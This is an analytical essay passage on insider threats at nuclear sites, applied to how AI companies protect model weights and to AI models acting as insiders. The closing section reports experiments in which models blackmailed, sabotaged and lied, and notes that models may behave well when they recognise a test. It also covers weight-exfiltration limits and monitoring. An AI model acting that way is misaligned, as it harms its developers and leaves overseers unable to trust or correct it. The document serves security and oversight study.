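Unlike the reconstructions of Fort Hood and similar disasters, site visits let an observer see how people normally behave, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

In the mid-2000s Bunn toured a Russian institute that kept weapons-grade material in a vault. Anyone leaving the vault had to pass two radiation detectors, an American one and a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays the building next door processed medical isotopes, and radiation from its chimney set off the American detector, so staff switched that detector off for the day. Every insider knew this and could have planned a theft for a Thursday. In 2001, American auditors at another Russian site photographed a security door that staff had propped open despite knowing the auditors were coming.

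American sites had similar problems. Y-12, in Tennessee, stores enough weapons-grade HEU for thousands of bombs. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through its fences, setting off several alarms, then hammered on the wall of the building that held the uranium and poured blood on it. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months. Armed guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, even though it was before dawn.

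The protesters were outsiders, but an insider could have exploited the same weaknesses. Bunn and Sagan call the episode a breakdown of security culture, which is fair to the managers, who tolerated the broken cameras and false alarms, but less fair to the guards. With no camera to consult, the guards had to check every alarm in person, and almost all were false. Most people would eventually stop checking, so repairing the cameras would have helped more than better attitudes.

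Earlier, in January 2004, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that Wackenhut, the company that supplied Y-12's guards, had cheated for years in the mock attacks meant to reveal such weaknesses. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, how many attackers there would be and where they would stage a diversion. The guards parked trucks as barricades, and the company swapped in its best guards and kept extra ones on standby. Several participants said the defenders had also disabled their laser-tag sensors so that attackers could not "kill" them. Wackenhut's force received ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses.

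In his exchange with Sagan that year, Bunn had proposed using mock attacks to find out how many guards a site needs, but the Y-12 results would have been useless for that. Bunn and Sagan acknowledge there is no easy way around this, because a surprise attack on armed guards could get the testers shot.

The study whose testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal, using only materials from an ordinary hardware shop, is more systematic than any of these visits. Some high-tech seals did worse than simple ones when people used them as they do in the field. The study is good evidence about seals and the usual ways of inspecting them, but weak evidence about culture. The visits are more relevant to culture, but a handful of memorable lapses can't show how common such lapses are. Regulators could collect that information, but in 2014 most countries did not even require nuclear operators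 to have a programme for assessing their security culture.

### Counting insider crimes

Incident counts should be better evidence of security culture than inspections or interviews, but most of the counts in the book come from outside the nuclear industry, and each depends heavily on how the researchers chose their cases.

The oldest is a 1990 RAND study of insider crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites. Besides the 41 percent figure for thefts by guards, it found that about 10 percent of the crimes involved several insiders working together. Bunn and Sagan quote both percentages without the number of cases behind them, so readers of their guide can't tell how reliable either one is.

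Conspiracies look much more common in a later study. In *The Perfect Heist*, a Sandia report, Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues (2015) examined 23 sophisticated thefts and attempted thefts of cash, jewels, art and other valuables. They found that multiple insiders were "not uncommon", and Bunn and Sagan go further in their slides, describing conspiracies as more common than single insiders in the same study. By far the most common type of insider was someone who helped under threat, often a threat to kill him or his family. The Northern Bank robbery fits this pattern. The thieves got into the two managers' homes by dressing as policemen.

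The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Lafleur and his colleagues looked for the biggest and cleverest thefts, and a gang that spends two years planning to rob a vault needs inside help more than a clerk who empties a till. Their figure is the better guide if nuclear theft resembles those heists, but Smirnov's theft looked more like the clerk's.

Summaries of the heist study have also made it sound stronger than it is. The study reported that "deceptions and insiders almost always play a role" in finding and exploiting weak points. Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat* (2019), left out the deceptions and said that insiders almost always played a role. Clopés and Balcells (2025), in *The Science of Art Theft*, applied much of the same method to 40 museum thefts since 1990 and found that the thieves mostly used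 brute force and that insiders were not the norm. Museums have to let the public in, so thieves have less need of an employee to open doors. A nuclear store is more like a bank vault. The museum study also relied on public sources, so it would have missed any insider who was never exposed.

For computer sabotage, Bunn and Sagan rely on a 2008 study from Carnegie Mellon University. Supervisors or colleagues had been concerned about 97 percent of the insiders before the sabotage, and 92 percent of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Well over half of the insiders already had a reputation for being disgruntled. Like the disaster cases, these figures leave out everyone who worried colleagues or lost a promotion but never committed sabotage.

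An invented example shows how far the 92 percent figure can help identify a saboteur. Suppose a company of 10,000 people has one saboteur a year, and 1,000 of its staff go through a bad event at work that year. Each of those 1,000 then has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being the saboteur, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the staff as a whole. The risk is nine times higher but still tiny. It would be absurd to treat all 1,000 as suspects, but it makes sense to cancel people's passwords on the day they leave, since this takes little effort and doesn't imply that anyone is a suspect.

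Disgruntlement may also matter less for theft than for sabotage. Bunn and Sagan admit that nobody knows how much it raises the risk of nuclear theft, and most of the seven nuclear insider cases were motivated by money. But these cases, too, often followed a bad event. Three came after pay cuts that followed the Soviet collapse, and in another a temporary worker was about to lose his job.

### What casinos and drug companies do

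Casinos and makers of narcotics have to protect small, valuable things from their own staff every day, and theft costs them money or their reputation. Bunn and Glynn (2013), in *Preventing Insider Theft*, asked what nuclear sites could learn from them. Glynn interviewed security managers at several casinos and at sites that made or distributed one heavily abused prescription drug, using a consistent set of questions. All the sites were in the United States, there were only a few of them, and the managers insisted on anonymity. Bunn and Glynn organised the answers around six questions:

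1. How does the organisation screen its staff and keep checking that they are trustworthy?
2. How does it train and motivate them to resist temptation and report problems?
3. How does it control, monitor and account for the things it protects?
4. How does it limit and watch people's contact with those things?
5. How does it investigate suspected insiders?
6. How does it test its defences and learn from experience?

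Casinos put most of their effort into the third and fourth. They assume ordinary employees may well be thieves, and one manager said rejecting everyone with a questionable past would rule out 90 percent of job applicants in Las Vegas. Visible security staff patrol the floor, while a separate surveillance team watches the cameras from secluded rooms. The surveillance team does not report to the general manager, in case he has something to hide. Two people count the cash, typically from different organisations, such as a cashier and a member of the state gaming commission.

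Drug companies also keep the site manager out of the security chain of command. They make pills in small batches so they can trace any loss to a particular batch. If a machine jams and spills pills on the floor, workers stop the line and account for every pill. But the companies rely more on their employees' sense of duty than casinos do. Several managers pointed out that their staff were licensed professionals. Bunn and Glynn suspect that this reflects the halo effect, since doctors and nurses steal drugs too.

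Casinos are a difficult case for the view that security is mostly culture, because they relied on cameras, counts and locked rooms. Their managers doubted that ordinary staff would report anything short of blatant misconduct, and put little effort into persuading them to. Yet several managers named anonymous tip lines as one of their most productive measures, so some employees evidently do report. Bunn and Glynn worry that constant suspicion weakens loyalty and may make theft more likely. Because they had no figures for losses at the sites, their study can't show whether the casinos' approach works better than the drug companies', or whether either works well.

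Both industries also tolerate small losses. The casino managers said a cashier could probably skim a few hundred dollars a day unnoticed. One casino dismisses cashiers whose counts are wrong by more than a set amount over twelve months, so a cashier who knows the limit can steal just below it. Drug makers often put a few extra pills in each bottle to be sure of meeting the contracted weight, and nobody would notice if the extras were stolen. Smirnov exploited the same kind of tolerance to steal uranium. A nuclear site can't accept such losses, because small thefts can add up to enough material for a bomb.

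Bunn and Glynn recommend constant video surveillance of vaults and of everyone handling material, more frequent accounting, and a signature from each person who touches the material. They also want organisations to reward staff who point out weaknesses. Some nuclear sites were already doing several of these things.

Bunn and Sagan's best idea is to choose the two people in the two-person rule from different departments, because strangers with different bosses are less likely to conspire or share a grievance. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, Bunn saw bunkers with two locks. The operations staff held one key and the security staff held the other. This helps against conspiracy but not against coercion, since a gang can take both employees' families hostage even if the employees work in different departments.

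They are more cautious about separating surveillance from security. A separate team is less likely to go easy on a well-liked colleague, but it sees only what the cameras show and may not know enough about people to interpret it.

### What nuclear specialists believe, and what they share

In 2012 Bunn and Eben Harrell, a colleague at the Project on Managing the Atom, asked nuclear security specialists which threats they took seriously. *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World* (2014) reports answers from eighteen countries. Bunn and Harrell sought two respondents in the United States, three in Russia and one in each other country, so the survey covers about twenty people. Israel and North Korea did not take part, and countries that had improved their security were probably more willing to answer.

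Specialists in nine of the eighteen countries rated a single insider as a highly credible threat. Specialists in only one country gave a small group of insiders that rating, and those in six rated a group as not credible. (Bunn and Sagan's guide makes the contrast slightly sharper, saying that most specialists found a single insider highly credible and none found a group so.) Bunn and Harrell call the low ratings for groups complacent, given how often insiders conspire elsewhere. But the respondents interpreted "credible" differently. When they rated a lone outsider, some judged whether anyone would try and others whether the attempt could succeed. A specialist who dismissed conspiracies may have meant that they were unlikely, or that his own site could defeat them.

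Some respondents also got facts wrong. The German specialist and two of the Russians said their countries had never hosted a foreign review of their nuclear security, though both countries had. The Russians may have misunderstood the question. One of the Americans reported an international review that had not yet taken place. If people in these jobs can be wrong about whether a review happened, their views on what caused a policy to change should be treated with some caution.

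The survey's main finding is that incidents drive reform, but the incident respondents mentioned most, the attack of 11 September 2001, came from outside. After revising their official assumptions about attackers, countries made their largest changes to the number, training and equipment of guards. Only the Chinese and Pakistani specialists reported dramatic changes in promoting security culture. Incidents may well lead governments to act against the kind of threat they have just seen, but an attack by outsiders does little to make them worry about insiders.

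In a later lecture at Harvard, *Cultures of nuclear security*, Bunn (2018) described national policy as a punctuated equilibrium, meaning long periods of stability broken by sudden change, and stressed that countries react differently to similar shocks. In the 2012 survey, for example, Canada reported dramatic changes to its guard forces, while Belgium still had no armed guards at its nuclear sites because the public disliked the idea of arming private guards.

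No international inspectorate can remove such differences. As Bunn explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Our nuclear insecurity* (2014), treaties let the IAEA check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, but each country decides for itself how well to guard it. Nearly 30 countries have since pledged to adopt national measures against insiders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which assesses countries' nuclear security, warns that threats and stocks of weapons-usable material are both growing.

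Sharing information about incidents would be a cheaper way to improve. In the United States, every nuclear power plant must report safety incidents, with an analysis of their causes, to an industry body called the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends the lessons to other plants and rates how well each one applies them. Bunn and Glynn found nothing comparable for security in 2013. Camp and Williams said the same in 2019, but their source was Bunn and Sagan's 2014 guide, so they don't provide independent confirmation. Operators may have begun to exchange reports privately since then, but outsiders would struggle to find out.

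Secrecy is the usual objection to sharing information about incidents, and Camp and Williams also cite embarrassment. Drug companies share despite both concerns. A company that reports a large theft to the industry's database can contact others that have had similar thefts, and the managers Glynn interviewed were enthusiastic about it. For a nuclear database, Bunn and Harrell propose leaving out each weakness until the site has fixed it.

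## Applying the lessons to AI companies and model weights

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Advice on protecting weights overlaps a good deal with Bunn and Sagan's, but little of it seems to come from them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point, cites neither the book nor the 2014 guide. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) deal directly with insiders but also cite neither.

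The overlap probably comes from shared sources, so the two bodies of advice do not independently confirm each other. For staff with direct access to the most sensitive weights, RAND recommends a scheme like the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which screens and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons. It also recommends a guide from Carnegie Mellon University, whose study of computer sabotage Bunn and Sagan used.

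### What RAND recommends, and where companies stand

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, only two of them specialists in insider threats, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Five of these work mainly through people. The table gives the experts' rough estimates of the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, so a thief might still need other steps.

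| Way in | Criminal groups | Capable states, routine operation | Leading states, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Gaining leverage over the company | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Access that the company's own leaders approve | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% |

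Bribery, extortion and planted candidates match the book's recruited, coerced and infiltrated insiders. The book's list has no equivalent for the last two rows, where the company itself lets the attacker in, perhaps under pressure from an investor. RAND also points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast may believe he is helping a group that wants to slow it down.

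RAND grades defences from security level 1 (SL1), which stops amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. No company could reach SL5 in 2024. Defence against insiders begins at SL3. A company at that level runs background checks on all staff, rescreens people with access every six months, and limits their number. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a restricted channel, at most 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. Some of its experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

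Sagan's argument about guards is also a reason to give few people access to model weights. At the same invented rate of one traitor in 1,000, the chance of at least one traitor is about 63 percent if 1,000 people have access and 2 percent if 20 do.

A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to protect against a disgruntled employee but not one backed by an intelligence agency. In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged this gap rather than assuming "not in my organisation". The report put sophisticated insiders out of scope because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

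Delaney and colleagues want developers to report regularly to regulators on the risks of using their models internally, and to put the material on insiders in a confidential annex so that it doesn't help a thief. The annex would say how many people have each kind of access, how the company vets them and how many it has flagged. They count a low number of flagged staff in a company's favour if its vetting is thorough. Even then, the number flagged would be a poor measure, and easier to misread than the number of people with access, because a low number may mean that nobody reports concerns, as apparently happened with Sharif Mobley's remarks at American nuclear plants.

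Private companies also lack the records that governments use for vetting. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. The paper lists vetting adapted to AI among the areas where companies and governments should work together, but not among its ten most important priorities. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranks second, and Bunn and Sagan found that the nuclear industry lacked such sharing.

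### From the vault to the server

RAND's counterpart to the vault is central storage. From SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and from SL3, it keeps them in a few managed places where researchers can't make further copies. Weights are easier to protect than uranium in one respect, because people who process uranium have to handle it, whereas researchers can query a model, and even train it further, through software that never reveals the weights. Smirnov stole uranium that he handled in his ordinary work, and limiting researchers to such software would remove the equivalent opportunity. The drawback is that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights.

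In an AI company, the equivalent of the two-person rule is approval by several people. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and copying the full weights also needs a senior executive's consent. On a network, however, one person using two accounts could give both approvals. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that a thief who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Security staff must also review sensitive actions, an arrangement similar to the one at Pantex, where different departments hold the two keys.

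RAND is weaker on coercion. It recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people with sensitive access, but only at SL5. Yet RAND itself estimates that even criminal groups have a good chance of succeeding with extortion, and the Northern Bank's robbers succeeded by holding only two families hostage.

In casinos, the surveillance team does not report to the general manager, and RAND's security levels give monitors some of the same independence. At SL4, hardware prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs, and staff know whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official. The security team can also veto decisions that would weaken security. But a company could do all this and still have its monitors report to the executive whose product launch they might delay, so the casinos' rule would be worth adding.

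Staff reporting needs little adaptation for AI companies. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour in almost 40 percent of cases. That is far below the 97 percent in the Carnegie Mellon study of sabotage. Colleagues may be less likely to notice a thief than a saboteur, though the two studies may have counted differently.

RAND says little about grievances, and one of its suggestions could backfire. It says companies might warn staff that they will "aggressively prosecute" any tampering with sensitive files, even through negligence. That would give an employee who has made a mistake a strong reason to hide it. RAND gives better advice on lost laptops, saying that employees should be able to report them easily and without blame.

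### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Nuclear material accounting detects theft because stolen material is missing from the inventory. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has to account for outgoing data instead.

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, a size some leading models had already reached by 2024, and the developer limits all data leaving the system to 1 megabyte a second. A thief using the whole channel would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to copy the weights out. If the thief first cut each weight from 16 bits to 4, which according to RAND can still leave a decent model, it would take less than three days.

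RAND's own limits are much stricter. At SL4 it suggests limiting outgoing data to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. A full copy would take twenty years, or five if the weights were stored at 4 bits each. But the same limit allows only about 400 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) a second, enough to serve a handful of people at a time. A company with millions of users would need many separately limited systems, or would have to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and barely disruptive, and others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

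For SL3, RAND suggests a ceiling of 1 percent a year for researchers who run their own code on the weights, but also a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, which is 60 percent of a 1-terabyte model.

A leak of weights is also permanent. Police recovered Smirnov's uranium, but nobody can recover a file that has spread across the internet. But stolen weights lose their value faster than HEU, which remains usable in a bomb for far longer than any security plan lasts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, notes that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original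 computing power, so protecting a model delays rivals but doesn't stop them for good.

A nuclear thief usually has to be in the building and carry the material out. AI staff often reach sensitive systems over a network, so an outsider with a stolen password looks like an employee. Defences against insiders are therefore more useful to an AI company, because they also work against hackers who pose as staff.

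Some of the most valuable secrets are in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. An insight can be short enough to explain over lunch or record with a device hidden in a meeting room, and limits on outgoing data won't prevent either. The people they consulted rated obtaining these secrets through people as highly feasible, even for the least capable attackers. Researchers used to an open scientific culture can reveal a lot by accident, in conversation or at a conference.

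Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest levels they would also restrict researchers' travel and communication. But divided knowledge is part of why the threat from Nidal Hasan was missed, so a company that divides up its research secrets should still send every security concern to one office.

Vetting can cast suspicion on innocent employees because of their background or their views about AI. Leading AI companies employ many researchers born abroad, and a company worried about Chinese espionage may be tempted to treat a Chinese background as a red flag. American law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and Wen Ho Lee's case shows how suspicion can harm an individual. If people recruiting insiders exploit employees' worries about the pace of AI progress, a security team may also start to treat such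 worries as a warning sign. Nearly everyone the team flagged for this would be innocent, and some would be the people most likely to report a real danger.

### Known incidents at AI companies

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. In 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, he took more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. According to American prosecutors, he pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files were tiny compared with model weights, so a limit on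 the volume of outgoing data would probably have missed them. With a stricter attitude to badges, Google might have become suspicious sooner.

ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. It denied rumours that the damage was tens of millions of dollars, and later sued him for about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that the intern resented the way his team allocated computing power. If that is right, the case fits the Carnegie Mellon finding that sabotage tends to follow a bad event at work.

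In 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two. Somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. That employee was an insider by the book's definition, and whoever leaked LLaMA probably was too, although the first did not work for Mistral and the second may not have worked for Meta. As of early December 2026 no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that one of its own employees stole the weights of an unreleased leading model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief can copy weights without anything going missing, and a company that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

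### AI systems as insiders

Developers and governments now give AI models access to sensitive systems. The Pentagon, for example, runs models on classified networks, and its general AI platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argue that a model with such access is an insider, since its access is authorised and it can use that access to do harm. Most American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel" and so may not cover models. Bunn and Sagan's definition has the same limitation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does cover models, as its insider security measures for developers include guarding against theft and sabotage by models.

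Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, complain that most personnel security specialists were not thinking about AI insiders and most AI experts were not thinking about insider risk. They want personnel security to help, but admit that many of its practices have little empirical evidence behind them, which is a reason to borrow from it selectively.

Models have blackmailed, sabotaged and lied in experiments. Pistillo and colleagues accept that this may not predict how models behave in real use, though they note that odd behaviour has occasionally appeared there too. They go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because several of the standard defences work differently on a model.

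Background checks work differently for AI models. A model has no former employers to ask, but its developer can put it through thousands of realistic temptations before giving it any access, which no employer can do with a job applicant. However, a model may behave well because it recognises a test, and Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests while spying for the Soviet Union. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want monitoring to continue for as long as the model is in use.

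The lessons about disgruntlement are harder to apply to AI models, which don't receive pay or promotions. The main worry is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and a complaints procedure would not obviously fix that. Models may still have some counterpart to a bad mood. Delaney and colleagues mention work at Anthropic that links negative "functional emotions" in a model to undesirable behaviour. It is an open question whether treating a model better would make it safer.

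The two-person rule fails if both members of the pair are copies of one model. If two employees each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying the company, the chance that both will is one in a million. But if a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that makes it misbehave in some situation, the chance that two copies will both misbehave in that situation is still 1 in 1,000, because they share the flaw. This is an example of Sagan's common-mode error. Bunn and Sagan advise pairing people from different departments, which suggests pairing a model with a human, or at least with a model from another developer.

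False alarms, by contrast, do less harm with models than with staff. Checking a model's work damages nobody's career, so an organisation can investigate much weaker signs. The limit is the reviewers' patience, which too many false alarms can wear out, as happened at Y-12.

Amy Zegart's explanation of Fort Hood needs the least adaptation. The army kept Hasan partly because it was short of psychiatrists, and a company whose researchers use a model all day has a similar reason to explain away the model's misbehaviour. The company would also lose every copy of the model at once by withdrawing it, whereas the army would have lost one doctor. Pistillo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and how to withdraw that access, which is sensible because the decision will be harder to make later.
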